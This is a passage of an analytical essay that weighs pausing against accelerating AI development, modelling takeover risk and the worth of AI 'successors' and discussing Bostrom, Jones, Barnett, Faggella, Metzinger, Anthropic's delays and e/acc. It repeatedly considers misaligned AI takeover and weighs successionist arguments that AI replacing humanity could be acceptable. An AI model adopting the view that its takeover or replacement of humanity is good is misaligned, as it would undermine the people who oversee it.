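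Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives no figure for *s* but expects the future to be much less good after a takeover by misaligned AI, even if humans survive. Moravec's view in *Mind Children*, as Pressman describes it, implies an *s* of about 1. Moravec thought natural selection would eventually push human and machine minds towards the same form, so it would make little difference which came first. Pressman doubts this, because a superintelligence planning on behalf of humans could steer the future away from that outcome. If Moravec were right, the two futures would be equally good only because nobody could protect what they valued in either.

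All of these figures are guesses. The first participant in the exchange had spent about a day on the question and believed that the people whose judgement they would trust had together spent less than three working years on it. When judging a pause, the relevant figure is the worth of the particular AIs whose takeover it would prevent. Pressman's 0.7 applies only if those AIs turn out to be humanlike. If half were humanlike and the other half worthless, the average would be 0.35, close to Christiano's guess.

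## Why some who value AI successors still favour waiting

Someone who would be glad to see AI inherit the world can still care a great deal which AI does. If developers used a pause to give AIs better values, or to learn which kinds of AI can have good lives, an AI that took over afterwards might be a better successor than one that took over today.

### What a better successor is worth

If waiting raises the successor value, *s*, the expected value of the future in the small model rises by the chance of takeover, *p*, times the increase in *s*. Suppose *p* is 10 per cent and waiting raises *s* from 0.3 to 0.4. The expected value then rises from 0.93 to 0.94, even if the chance of takeover stays the same. Removing one percentage point of takeover risk when *s* is 0 would produce the same gain of 0.01. If waiting both raised *s* to 0.4 and removed one percentage point of risk, the total gain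 would be 0.016.

Even people who see no long-run loss in a takeover therefore have a reason to wait, because raising *s* from 1 to 1.1 is worth as much as raising it from 0.3 to 0.4. The reason is stronger for those who, like Sutton, think succession is inevitable. If *p* is 100 per cent, the same rise in *s* is worth 0.1, ten times as much.

The shorter the future, the more *s* has to rise to justify a ten-year pause. If *p* is 10 per cent and *s* starts at 0.3, the rise needed is about a ten-millionth for a future of a billion years, about 0.01 for ten thousand years, and about 0.09 for a thousand years. In the thousand-year case, going from 0.3 to 0.4 would barely be enough.

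If waiting made successors worse, the same arithmetic would be an argument against waiting. A successionist who wants to wait therefore needs some reason to think that extra time would improve the AIs.

### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella's position depends on getting the right successor. In a WIRED report that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, he describes the "moral aim" of advanced AI as creating a mind with enough power and wisdom that people would "gladly prefer" to let it decide the future in humanity's place. This standard is demanding, since anyone with that preference presumably expects the AI to create a better future than humanity would. That means an *s* above 1, whereas Christiano's good successor needs only 0.9.

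Faggella's successor must be powerful and wise, and his image of consciousness as a flame suggests that it must also have experiences and be able to take them further than humans can. Consciousness is also the condition for stepping aside in *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, his interview with the cosmologist Martin Rees on The Trajectory podcast. Power is by far the easiest of these traits to measure, and it is the one developers compete over. They could build something extremely powerful long before anyone could tell whether it was wise or felt anything.

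*The SDGs of Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Faggella's firm Emerj, predicts that the default will be an arms race in which the most powerful country or group dominates the rest. It proposes adding two long-term goals to the United Nations' existing ones on poverty and hunger. Countries would first agree on which posthuman futures to pursue and which to avoid. They would then monitor research worldwide and hold back any AI or brain enhancement that an international body considered "unsafe for now". Since nobody could inspect the code on every computer, monitors would have to rely on indirect signs of dangerous work.

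Holding back whatever is unsafe for now counts as a pause if the term is defined broadly, though Emerj doesn't say how long it should last. Emerj expects the leading countries and companies to resist international governance and push for speed, while those with little chance of winning ask for slower development. It calls the whole scheme "unreasonably optimistic to hope for" but thinks it is worth trying, because many people once thought the United Nations was impossible too.

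Faggella also treats the decision to build such an AI as political. On the London Futurists podcast, he discussed a "political singularity", when the public realises that the most important political question is whether to create an AI with godlike powers, and under what conditions. He does not seem to trust AI companies to raise this question. According to Futurism, he told WIRED that the big labs know artificial general intelligence is likely to end humanity, but don't talk about it because "the incentives don't permit it".

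People with very different hopes for AI could support the same restrictions. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, argued at Faggella's New York symposium that AI could remain just a tool, according to Vox. Faggella wants a different future, but both could back a treaty that stopped companies from racing. They would have to disagree only once somebody built an AI that Faggella considered a worthy successor.

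In an online debate about successionism, one reader asked people to imagine that, fifty years from now, they know an AI so compassionate and intelligent that they would rather leave the future to it than have children. If they would be right to feel that way then, the reader asked, why not accept the idea now? This is a fair objection to ruling out succession for ever. But the future judgement would be about a particular AI they had known for some time, so expecting to make it gives them no reason to leave the future to an AI they don't yet know.

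### Waiting for the sake of the AIs

In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a global ban, lasting until 2050, on research meant to create artificial consciousness or known to risk creating it. He argued that we should never risk adding to the total suffering in the universe without very good reasons. Conscious machines might greatly outnumber humans, and if they suffered, the harm could be irreversible. Metzinger thinks it is unethical to take such a large risk when nobody can calculate it, because we have no good theory of consciousness, or of suffering in anything other than a biological brain.

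Thomas Metzinger regards the evolution of animals that can suffer as a first "explosion" of suffering, and wants to prevent a second. He also thinks preventing suffering matters more than increasing happiness. Bostrom's argument that an astronomical number of possible lives could go unlived is therefore a weak objection to Metzinger's ban, because leaving a happy machine unbuilt does not make it suffer.

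Metzinger wanted scientists to spend the ban studying suffering, and was willing to lift or extend the ban depending on what they found. As a start, he proposed four conditions that any suffering being must meet. Two of them are that it must be conscious and have a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences the suffering as its own. If engineers could reliably ensure that a machine failed to meet at least one of the four, it could not suffer.

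He admitted that this research might produce the first suffering machines, or help malicious people cause suffering more effectively. Companies might also have a motive to build machines that suffer, if machines learned faster from pain they couldn't switch off.

The ban could cover very little or almost everything, depending on what counts as knowingly risking consciousness. A developer who is sure that language models feel nothing could carry on, while one who gives them a 1 per cent chance of feeling something arguably could not. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collects the views of 272 experts, who disagree about the risk. One called the chance that current methods will lead to conscious or otherwise morally important beings "exceedingly low", though not zero. In another comment, an expert warned that treating advanced AIs as mere tools could normalise "a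 profound moral catastrophe".

*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) rejects Metzinger's argument as a category error and describes him as fearing an explosion of "human-like suffering". But Metzinger also worried that machines might suffer in ways we could neither imagine nor detect.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) suggests that we may never be certain whether AIs have wellbeing, in which case a ban that lasted until we understood machine suffering might never end. But it also warns that our ability to create new kinds of being is outpacing the social practices we need to accommodate them. A pause could give those practices time to develop even if the philosophical question stayed open, since people often make rules for things they don't fully understand.

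A ban on artificial consciousness might also miss some of the AIs that matter. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, some comments suggested that welfare depends on having real goals or desires, with or without experience. If so, an unconscious machine could still be harmed. The survey also included doubts that humans would grant AIs costly welfare rights unless humans benefited too. One suggestion was to give AIs property and contract rights, which might make them less dangerous as well as better off. If people treat AIs well only out of self-interest, a pause would not be enough without such an incentive.

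Other researchers have asked for preparation instead of a ban. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) summarises a 2024 report by Long and colleagues, who want companies to acknowledge that AI welfare matters, test their systems for signs of consciousness or agency, and adopt policies based on the results. The paper also mentions a stricter view, that we must not create conscious machines until we can guarantee their well-being. No parent could meet that standard for a child, so someone who holds it needs to explain why machines are different. One reason might be Metzinger's worry about scale, since a mistake in one design could affect millions of copies.

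A general pause in developing more capable AI is a poor substitute for any of these measures. Companies could still run millions of copies of their existing models, and if those models can suffer, they would go on suffering throughout the pause.

### How delay could make the successor worse

In the 2025 discussion of his argument, Barnett suggested that delay could do lasting harm by keeping human values dominant. He said AIs might develop better moral values than humans, and thought there was about as much evidence for this as for the opposite. If they did, a pause might entrench the worse values, a long-run loss that would vastly outweigh any harm from going faster. He offered this as the reverse of the case for delay, to show that caution is not automatically the right default. His own case for speed relies mainly on the interests of people alive today.

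Suppose he is right about AI values, and *s* is 1.5. If *p* is 10 per cent and developers used a pause to make AIs more like us, reducing *s* to 1, the expected value of the future would fall by 0.05.

Forethought has published a related argument for eventually handing control to AIs that pursue what is good. The argument is that the default future is likely to fall far short of what is possible, and the handover would only have to do better than that default. But someone has to work out how to build such AIs, so the argument supports speed only if developers are already on course to build them.

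A short pause is also unlikely to entrench human values by itself, since people's values would presumably keep changing during it, as they always have. The bigger danger is that people would later build AIs that permanently enforced the values of one moment, which they could do with or without a pause. An AI that took over tomorrow could also entrench its own values. A very long pause is more worrying, because the worldwide monitoring needed to enforce it might give some government lasting power over everyone else.

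Delay could also let less careful developers take the lead. For example, suppose a future without an AI takeover is worth 1, and a careful company is ahead. Its AI has a 10 per cent chance of taking over, in which case it would create a future worth 0.4. A pause would raise the value of that future to 0.5. A careless rival's AI has a 20 per cent chance of taking over and would create a future worth only 0.2. If only the careful company pauses, the pause does more harm than good once the chance of losing the lead to the rival exceeds about one in eleven. Some opponents of slowing down add that computing power and algorithms would keep improving during a pause, which could make it easier for a badly designed AI to take over later.

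This objection is serious against a pause by one company or country, but much weaker against one that binds everybody. The rival might also have its own reasons to slow down. In *Against Racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and a co-author argue that even self-interested countries have less reason to race than many people believe, because racing is riskier and benefits them less than its advocates suppose. If governments came to accept this argument, the careful company would be less likely to lose its lead by waiting.

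### What evidence would help

Nobody can observe how an AI would use the universe before handing it over, so the evidence has to be indirect. Researchers could compare equally capable AIs whose developers had spent different amounts of time working on the AIs' values. They could test whether the AIs that received more of this work were kinder to beings that could do nothing for them in return, even when kindness interfered with a task. A lasting improvement would suggest that waiting raises *s*. If the extra work changed only how the AIs talked about morality, or how they behaved when they suspected a test, there would be much less reason to wait.

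Evaluating Barnett's suggestion requires comparing AIs with humans. If AIs with very little moral training consistently treated animals and other AIs better than people do, the worry about entrenching human values would be much more convincing. The worry would be weaker if people became more willing to protect digital minds as evidence that those minds have welfare grew stronger, because keeping humans in control for longer would then improve human values.

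Good behaviour in small tests might not last once an AI had real power, so none of these results could settle the question alone. The danger from careless rivals is easier to study because outsiders can see how quickly competitors catch up when one company slows down. Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model is a small test of this, although the company would also have to show what it had done to improve the model's values during those weeks.

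## The case for speed that counts only people alive now

The main argument for acceleration is that superintelligence is the best hope of living longer for people alive today, most of whom will die within a few decades unless medicine improves enormously. The argument assigns no value to AI successors. Someone who accepts it can think an AI takeover would be a catastrophe, however happy the AIs were afterwards, and still oppose a pause because people would die waiting.

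### Existing people in Bostrom's original argument

Bostrom took the impersonal view in his 2003 argument for caution. In the same paper he considered the person-affecting view, on which human extinction is bad because it cuts lives short, not because it prevents new ones.

If nobody alive now will live to see space settled, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each person. Bostrom thought this would be a disaster on roughly the same scale as world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be one important goal among several. But he also thought there was at least a 1 per cent chance that medicine would halt ageing in time for some people alive now to benefit from the settlement of space. They might then live for billions of subjective years. If extra years don't lose value as they accumulate, even a small chance of that could be worth more than an ordinary lifetime.

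This gives existing people a strong reason to avoid extinction, but also a reason to hurry, since dying of old age would end their chance just as surely. Someone who counts only existing people therefore has to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk of dying of old age.

### Forty years against 1,400

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom works out that balance in detail. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation that might kill them at once, but who will eventually die of the disease without it.

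His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries die at a rate of about 0.07 per cent a year, and if medicine could keep everyone at that rate for ever, they would live for another 1,400 years on average. Suppose that launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability *x* and otherwise provides this medicine. Remaining life expectancy after a launch is then (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years if *x* is below about 97 per cent.

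The threshold is so high because the life people could gain is 35 times as long as the life they would risk. If superintelligence added only 20 years, extending remaining life from 40 years to 60, the same calculation would give a threshold of 33 per cent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the threshold would be 67 per cent.

Bostrom later explained in an online discussion that he meant only that life expectancy would rise at any risk below 97 per cent, not that a risk that high was acceptable. The model leaves out the option of launching later, when the risk might be smaller.

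### How long to wait

His next model adds that option. Before superintelligence, people die at a constant rate of one in 40 a year. Meanwhile, safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but fewer of the people now alive will still be there to benefit. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ is the death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the death rate afterwards (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. For a starting risk of 50 per cent, the formula gives these waits:

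| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Launch when the risk reaches | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Already low enough | None |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

The longest waits are in the middle of the table. If safety research is very slow, people die during the wait without the launch becoming much safer, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. In the 5 per cent row, waiting 8.8 years raises life expectancy from 700 years to 774.

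These are much higher risks than someone who counted future generations would accept. In the earlier example based on Binder's model, where research also removed a tenth of the risk each year, it made sense to wait until the risk had fallen to about 1 per cent, whereas here it makes sense to launch at 19 per cent. The thresholds differ because the only loss from waiting that Binder's planner counts is the chance that something else ends civilisation, while Bostrom's planner also counts every ordinary death.

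But Bostrom's model greatly exaggerates how many people would die during a short wait. It assumes that one in 40 people, or 2.5 per cent, die each year, whereas the 170,000 daily deaths he cites amount to less than 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year. A constant death rate conveniently gives an average remaining life of 40 years, but most of the deaths will actually come later, when today's young people are old. With a death rate of 1 per cent, which is closer to what we can expect over the next two decades, the best wait in the 10 per cent row rises from 9.4 years to about 17, and the risk at launch falls from 19 per cent to 8 per cent.

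Bostrom also tries discounting future years by 3 per cent, which makes the distant future count for less and lengthens the best wait in the 10 per cent row from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years. Further improvements shorten it by less and less. Even if life were infinitely good, the best wait would be 3.6 years, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it.

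He also accounts for people's caution about their own lives. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once, even though the average outcome is no worse than refusing. Including this caution makes the best wait longer, but usually not by much.

The timing of a pause matters as well as its length. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up sharply once developers have the actual system to study, then slow down again as they solve the easier problems. On that assumption, the best plan is often to reach the required capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the system keeps failing safety tests, the pause should be longer.

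This plan needs someone who can stop at the right moment. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using up its lead on safety work, because such a pause needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, so a company could easily hurry and then have no time left to pause.

Bostrom leaves out future generations and digital minds, so the successor value, *s*, doesn't appear in these calculations. The results don't depend on thinking well of AI successors, but they do depend on giving no weight to humanity's future beyond the people now alive.

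### How much extra wealth is worth dying for

Superintelligence might also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asked how much extinction risk that gain would justify. In his model, a version of which appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024, the answer depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

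Jones starts from the finding that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. He supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction. Under these assumptions, society should keep using AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their annual consumption. Beyond that point, another year of 10 per cent growth no longer makes up for another 1 per cent risk of extinction.

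Suppose first that utility is logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. If the annual risk of extinction is 1 per cent, society should then run the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction over that time. If the annual risk is 2 per cent, it should not use the AI at all.

Economists often assume that extra consumption loses its value faster than that. They measure this with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. If the coefficient is 2, each doubling of consumption adds only half as much well-being as the one before, and there is a limit to how good wealth can make life. On Jones's figures, a year of life has a utility of 6 at today's consumption and 7 at infinite consumption. Society should then run the AI for only four and a half years and accept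 a 4 per cent risk.

Jones then considers a single, immediate risk, assuming that without AI consumption grows at 2 per cent a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth taking for 10 per cent growth or for infinite consumption, with and without a doubling of life expectancy.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and 200-year lives | Infinite consumption and 200-year lives |
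|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

In the lower two rows, even infinite wealth justifies only a small extinction risk, while longer lives justify a risk of more than one in four. Jones explains that mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". People who already have plenty gain little from more consumption, but an extra year of good life is worth about as much to them as each year they already expect.

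His planner also counts people born later, so the model is not strictly person-affecting. But the results in the table depend only on the discount rate minus the birth rate, a difference he sets at 1 per cent. Someone who ignored births and discounted the future by 1 per cent a year would get the same figures.

The case for speed therefore depends much more on medicine than on economic growth. If an AI made everyone rich without helping them live longer, a person with these preferences would have little reason to risk their life for it. Jones also leaves out the possibility that waiting could make AI safer. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) adds it and, after a 2025 correction to its code, reports that a pause is the best choice in some cases where the original results had shown no pause.

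### The deaths during a pause

Barnett put the same trade-off in terms of deaths in a 2025 exchange with the critic who had accused him of shifting the burden of proof. He supposed that AI had a 2 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe and that a ten-year pause would halve that chance. At about 68 million deaths a year, 680 million people, or 8.3 per cent of everyone alive, would die during the pause. The pause would lower each person's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by only one percentage point. On these figures, even a two-year pause with the same benefit would not be worthwhile, since about 1.7 per cent of people would die in the meantime.

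This assumes that without the pause, AI would have saved everyone who died during those ten years. But new treatments need clinical trials and take time to reach billions of people. Barnett also counts a 90-year-old's death the same as a child's. He argues that this is fair because AI medicine would give both a very long life. If it gave everyone only a few more years, the child would lose far more. A rough calculation, using Bostrom's estimate that the average person has 40 years left, suggests that the pause would save more years of life than it lost if AI medicine added less than about five and a half years per person.

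The critic accepted that if future lives had no value, a pause that lowered the risk by less than about one percentage point per year would be bad on utilitarian grounds. But he expected a notably larger reduction, though he admitted this was controversial. He also thought it might be possible to get many of the benefits of a pause while still allowing much better medical research.

The critic was in his mid-twenties and thought he was unlikely to die of natural causes in the next 20 years, so slowing AI down seemed very much in his personal interest. He said he would be much more opposed to a slowdown if he expected to die of old age within five years. Barnett replied that a typical 25-year-old American man has a 4.3 per cent chance of dying before 45, and asked whether he had any old relatives he cared about.

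### Delays of days and weeks

The same method applies to the much shorter delays that Anthropic announced or proposed in November 2026. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates the effects of several of them. He expects the six-week delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run to postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

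Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026) use the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long each wait would delay superintelligence (*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). The table multiplies the delays by 170,000 deaths a day and shows how much a measure would have to lower the risk of extinction to save as many existing people as might die during the delay.

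| Measure | Estimated delay | Deaths during the delay | Matching cut in risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days | 340,000 to 510,000 | 0.004 to 0.006 |
| 14-day waiting period | 37 days | 6.3 million | 0.08 |
| 60-day waiting period | 126 days | 21 million | 0.26 |
| Two-year pause | 730 days | 124 million | 1.5 |

These death counts are upper limits, because they assume that superintelligence would stop everyone from dying on the day it arrived. Half a million deaths is still a lot, but the reduction in risk needed to offset them, 0.006 percentage points, is very small. If the risk of extinction from AI is 10 per cent, six weeks of extra security and alignment work would need to remove about 1/1,700 of that risk.

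Small delays might fail even this test if they achieve nothing. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait inadequate and compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland believes getting the risk very low would take many years and probably an international agreement. If they are right, Bostrom's short pause at the end would leave a great deal of danger, although a planner who counts only people alive now might still choose to launch.

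### Consent and what people want

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström wrote one of the harshest responses to Bostrom's paper. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), he complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. A heart patient chooses whether to have the operation, but nobody has asked the world's population about superintelligence. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority.

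A supporter of speed could reply that people with fatal diseases haven't consented to a pause either. A vote would not remove this difficulty, because a healthy majority might choose to wait while a dying minority lost its only chance of survival. But waiting would leave that minority with the prospects people have always had, while a company that launched without asking could kill people who would have lived for decades and never wanted to take the risk.

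Häggström also doubts that most people want what the model assumes. He suspects that few would accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. Other readers pointed out that people want their children to have happy lives, and that many would like the world to continue after them or to remain one they can understand. If Bostrom's defenders answer that people are confused about their own interests, Häggström considers that unacceptably paternalistic when everyone's life is at stake.

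Bostrom thinks people's concerns for their families roughly cancel out, because people who love their grandchildren have a reason to wait and people who love their grandparents have a reason to hurry. But he considers only living relatives. In the online discussion, he agreed that people also care about whether the world continues, and said he would endorse the person-affecting view only as one part of ethics. He also argued that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on distant generations.

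Even modest concern for later generations changes the result of Bostrom's model considerably. One reader adjusted the model by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who came after them. With a starting risk of 50 per cent and safety research that removes 5 per cent of the remaining risk each year, this lengthens the wait before launch from 8.8 years to about 22. The risk at launch falls by half, from 32 per cent to 16, while existing people give up relatively little.

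The same reader noticed that the model treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97 per cent of people. The reader thought almost everyone would be horrified by a plan to kill 97 per cent of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. That plan would at least leave some people to carry on, so anyone who cares at all about the future should think the gamble with everyone's life is worse.

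Bostrom answered that deliberately killing people may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, and that a lottery would make the lives of the survivors and the dead very unequal. Those are good reasons to reject the lottery, but they do not make the gamble any better. Jones acknowledges that his model has the same feature and that many people would want to be more careful about extinction than about the same expected number of separate deaths.

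### Other ways to live longer

Bostrom's comparison would look very different if people could live much longer without superintelligence. In his example, if we learned that ordinary medicine would cut age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence. Most people would still be alive, and their risk of dying during the wait would be lower than the risk of dying during a ten-year wait today.

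One critic objected that Bostrom models the pace of safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Another reader suggested cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, as a safer route to a longer life. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics, or better still in longevity medicine, would make a longer wait worthwhile. He thought there was a reasonable chance that existing technology could preserve people successfully, but noted that hardly anyone uses it and that longevity medicine had advanced slowly.

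How much these alternatives matter depends on what a pause covers. A pause on more capable general systems could still let researchers use existing AI to find drugs, and the better those tools already are, the fewer people would die because of the delay. Bostrom gives this as an extra reason to pause late, when AI short of superintelligence might already have sped up medicine. A pause that also stopped medical AI would be much harder to defend to someone who counts only people alive now.

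### Who gains and who takes the risk

Average life expectancy hides large differences between people. Someone with terminal cancer has little to lose from an early launch, while a healthy child could lose 70 or 80 years. Bostrom adds that people who are poor or miserable now have more to gain from a better world, so giving extra weight to the worst off favours going faster. In Jones's model, the case for speed is also stronger for people who have very little, because extra consumption is worth much more to them.

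But this assumes that the worst off would share in the benefits. Several readers doubted that everyone would get a longer life, and some feared that whoever controlled superintelligence would mistreat the powerless. If only one person in ten got the 1,400 years and everyone else kept their 40, Bostrom's threshold would fall from 97 per cent to 77 per cent. If only one in a hundred did, it would be 25 per cent. A person who knew they would get nothing would have no reason to accept any additional risk of death. Lives worse than death would lower the threshold further, but the model does not include them.

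The question of who would control the treatments therefore matters most to the people with the strongest reason to hurry. Guaranteeing them access would strengthen the case for speed more than a more precise estimate of the risk would.

### Whether delaying a cure harms anyone

In another discussion, Barnett argued that a person who delays a cancer cure harms the patients who die before it is developed. His opponent answered that patients can sue a factory that gave them cancer, but not a scientist who retired a year before discovering a cure or a government agency that refused a grant. On this view, the disease kills the patients, and the person who delayed the cure has only failed to save them.

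Barnett replied that a government banning AI research would be more like someone holding a gun to a surgeon's head. This is a strong answer because a ban, unlike the scientist's retirement, stops other people from helping. But we also forbid surgeons from trying treatments that might kill people in the next ward. If AI development endangers people who never agreed to it, the factory comparison fits the developer better than the regulator.

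The distinction between harming and failing to help can justify asking for stronger evidence before imposing a ban. It doesn't determine how many people would live or die, and a utilitarian who counts only existing people would give 68 million deaths a year the same weight whoever was responsible.

### When these numbers decide

The deaths during a pause matter on almost any moral view, but they settle whether to pause only for someone who leaves future generations out. Some people never count future generations. Others leave them out for the reasons Barnett gives, that AIs would replace them or that nobody can predict effects that distant.

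Counting future people could make his ten-year pause worthwhile. The pause would save 82 million existing people in expectation, but 680 million would die while it lasted, a net loss of about 600 million. It would also raise the chance that humanity has a future by one percentage point. If each future life counts as much as a present one, and an AI-run future would be worthless, the pause breaks even if humanity's future would contain about 60 billion people, or four to five centuries of births at today's rate. Thorstad cites a projection in which only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. On that projection, the pause would lose more lives than it saved even if all future people were counted.

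If *s* is 0.9, the pause breaks even only if the human future contains about 600 billion people, because AI successors would make up for most of the loss. If *s* is 1, no number of future people is enough, and the comparison is between 82 million lives and 680 million.

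## Acceleration arguments that leave the successor premise unstated

Barnett says he doesn't think replacement by AI would be an astronomical loss, so readers can judge how much of his case depends on that view. Many other advocates of acceleration never say what an AI-run future would be worth. Some of their arguments don't depend on this, but others fail unless the successor value, *s*, is high.

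### Setting the successor value to zero

One can test whether an argument depends on the successor premise by setting *s*, the value of a future in which AI has replaced humanity, to 0 and checking whether the conclusion still follows. The author's other assumptions stay the same, including the odds of takeover, the effects of a pause and whose lives count. Benefits to people still count, even if AI provides them.

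Suppose two people oppose a ten-year pause. One thinks it would delay medicine and do nothing to prevent a takeover, so she can set *s* to 0 and still oppose it. The other expects it to lower the chance of takeover by one percentage point, but thinks a takeover would only replace one civilisation with another. If the future lasts a billion years, setting *s* to 0 makes the benefit of the pause about a million times its cost, so he would have to change his mind.

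Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing passes this test because it assigns no value to AI successors. An argument can pass and still be unsound, and it may pass only because its author never considers takeover. An author whose argument fails may not be a successionist, because the unstated premise may be something else, such as a belief that takeover is extremely unlikely. Barnett charges in turn that the case for delay hides a preference for our own species, which can be checked by running the same test with *s* set to 1.

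### When "civilisation" stands in for humanity

The premise is easy to miss when one word, such as "civilisation" or "intelligence", can cover both humans and AIs. Most people would agree that civilisation should keep growing, because they imagine people prospering. But if a civilisation of machines also counts, they have agreed to growth that might not include any people.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded in 2022 under the name Beff Jezos. An early statement of its ideas, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, is by Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), who argue roughly as follows:

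1. Matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture more usable energy and turn it into entropy.
2. Life and intelligence are good at this, so the universe favours them.
3. Capitalism is a form of intelligence too, because it moves resources to whatever helps civilisation grow.
4. We should therefore follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up.

In the third step, "civilisation" still sounds like human society. The authors later write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and that intelligence will have to move into other materials to reach the stars. So they do state the successor premise, but a reader who accepted the earlier steps thinking of human prosperity has already agreed to more than they may have realised.

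If *s* is 0, the main argument fails, because the universe would be tending toward a worthless future and nobody would have a reason to speed it up. The argument is weak even if *s* is high, because a physical tendency toward a future is not a reason to help bring it about. One reader of the notes imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the ecosystem.

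Beff Jezos and bayeslord give one reason to expect successors to have some value. They think nobody needs to worry about "zombies", meaning intelligent machines without experiences, because conscious machines would outcompete them. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* includes a defence of Verdon, that he plainly cares about consciousness and that some of the hostility to e/acc may come from confusion over terms, because his "posthumans" would include people who had uploaded their minds.

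Both points are fair, but the notes contain no evidence that conscious machines would win. Even if they did win, they might not be happy, because competition favours whatever spreads. Chickens, for example, are the most numerous birds on Earth, and most of them live on factory farms.

In another part of the notes, which has nothing to do with successors, the authors argue that central planners can't predict complicated systems and that heavy regulation slows improvement by making everything alike. They borrow a theorem from the biologist Ronald Fisher, which implies that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members' fitness varies more. Someone who thinks an AI-run future would be worthless could accept all this for phones or medicines. But a population improves this way only if it survives its failed experiments, so for advanced AI the authors also need to show that no single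 experiment could end in a takeover.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sounds similar in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He lists Beff Jezos and bayeslord among his "patron saints" and writes that technology's ultimate mission is to advance "life" on Earth and in the stars. But the list also includes Adam Smith and Ada Lovelace, so it doesn't show that he shares every view of the people on it. His reasons for speed are nearly all about humans. He wants cheaper goods, higher wages, cures for common causes of death, and a population of 50 billion people or more.

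Kulveit quotes a passage from the manifesto as an example of the "might makes right" thinking that successionists could draw on. The passage glorifies conquest, but the conquerors are people, whom Andreessen calls the masters of technology.

Andreessen's case for speed therefore holds when *s* is 0, as long as AI stays under control. He writes that any slowdown will cause deaths, and that letting people die when AI could have saved them is a form of murder. This counts against a pause only if the pause would cause more deaths than it prevents. Andreessen doesn't estimate how many deaths a pause would prevent or make an argument about the size of the existential risk. He lists "existential risk" among the names of a campaign to demoralise society.

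Andreessen's hope for a human population of 50 billion makes that argument harder to defend. Barnett's hypothetical ten-year pause would break even at about 60 billion future people, and a population of 50 billion would have that many children in about a century at present lifespans. Anyone who counts future people and thinks Andreessen's population is achievable therefore has a stronger reason to accept the pause than someone who expects humanity to dwindle.

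### When inevitability stands in for approval

If something is bound to happen, asking whether it is good can seem pointless. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces in which AIs learn to do entire jobs. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they argue that AI will eventually replace nearly all human labour whatever anyone decides, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten this or wait for others to do it.

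Their evidence is mostly historical. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for the telephone on the same day. Aztec and Spanish societies had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, currency and professional armies. They conclude that societies discover the same technologies in roughly the same order.

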